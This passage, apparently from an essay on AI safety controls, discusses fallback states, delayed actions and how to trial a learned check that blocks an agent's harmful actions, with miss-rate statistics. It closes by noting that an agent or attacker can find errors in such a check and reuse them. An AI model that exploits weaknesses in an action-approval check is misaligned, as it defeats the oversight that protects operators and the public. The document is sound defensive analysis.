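| Changing the rate of a patient's drug drip | Return to the rate a nurse last set | The patient's condition has changed |
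| Sending a payment | Hold it for a day and allow cancellation | Nobody notices the mistake within the day |
| Publishing personal data | None | Always |

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that, until people can intervene, a group of jets could fly in circles that don't cross. A drug drip or power plant needs a similar holding state, designed and tested before the AI takes over. That state may be safe only for a limited time, so people must be able to reach the system within that time.

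Delaying an action can help when its effect can't be undone. A payment held for a day can be cancelled until the day ends. An operator can also start small, for example by sending a message to ten customers before sending it to 10,000. For actions like publishing personal data, the operator can only require a person's approval or not let the agent do them.

In uncertain cases, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control, because a trained pilot is usually right. A gatekeeper for an untrusted AI has to block any action it can't confirm is safe, so it would interfere far more often than the system that F-16 pilots came to accept.

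### A trial without power to block

A learned check could begin without the power to block actions. Suppose an agent carries out 2,000 low-stakes actions a day, such as updating customers' addresses. For 30 days a world model predicts the result of each action, but every action goes ahead, even when the model predicts a bad result. Staff then compare all the predictions with what happened.

If the model misses no harm in these 60,000 actions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000, on its rate of missed harms. At 2,000 actions a day, the model could still miss one harm every ten days. Lowering the limit to one missed harm a year would take three years of trials without a miss.

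Another rule of thumb from Bloomfield and Rushby is that after a period of testing without failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another period of the same length without failure is about even. By this rule, 30 clean days would give only a 50% chance of 30 more. They say aviation does better because engineers can understand a system well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. With that confidence, a clean test justifies expecting a clean run about ten times as long. The operator can then widen use in stages, with each stage providing evidence for the next. This may not work for learned systems, because nobody understands them well enough to have that initial confidence.

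A trial with no misses is also weak evidence about the model if the agent rarely proposed anything harmful. A model that caught all 20 harmful actions in a trial could still be missing up to 14% of such actions. Like the F-16 pilots, testers can create dangerous situations on purpose, in this case by running known harmful actions in a copy of the system. Catching 3,000 out of 3,000 would put the miss rate below 0.1%. At a miss rate of 0.1%, an agent that proposed two harmful actions a day would get about one through every 500 days, provided that real harmful actions resembled the ones tested.

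The trial also measures false alarms, which the F-16 pilots cared about most. If the model flags 300 of the 60,000 actions and 280 prove harmless, staff would face about nine needless refusals a day. If they accept that, the operator could let the model block this type of action. Each riskier type would begin with its own trial.

The limit of one missed harm in ten days assumes that the actions are independent and that staff notice every harm within the trial. But many of the actions will be near copies of one another. If the 60,000 amounted to only 1,000 different cases, the limit would be 0.3%, or six missed harms a day. Some harms, like the silent loss of a backup, also take longer than the trial to appear.

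The actions must stay the same as well. An agent's record on address changes is not evidence of how it will handle payments, and a new version of the agent may handle even address changes differently.

The final assumption is that nobody is optimising against the model. It fails if an attacker probes the check for weaknesses, or if developers train the agent to get its actions approved. The pilot who tested Guardrails was also trying to get past it, but the jet responded to the controls in the same way however often he tried. A learned model's errors also persist between attempts, so an agent that finds one can use it again.
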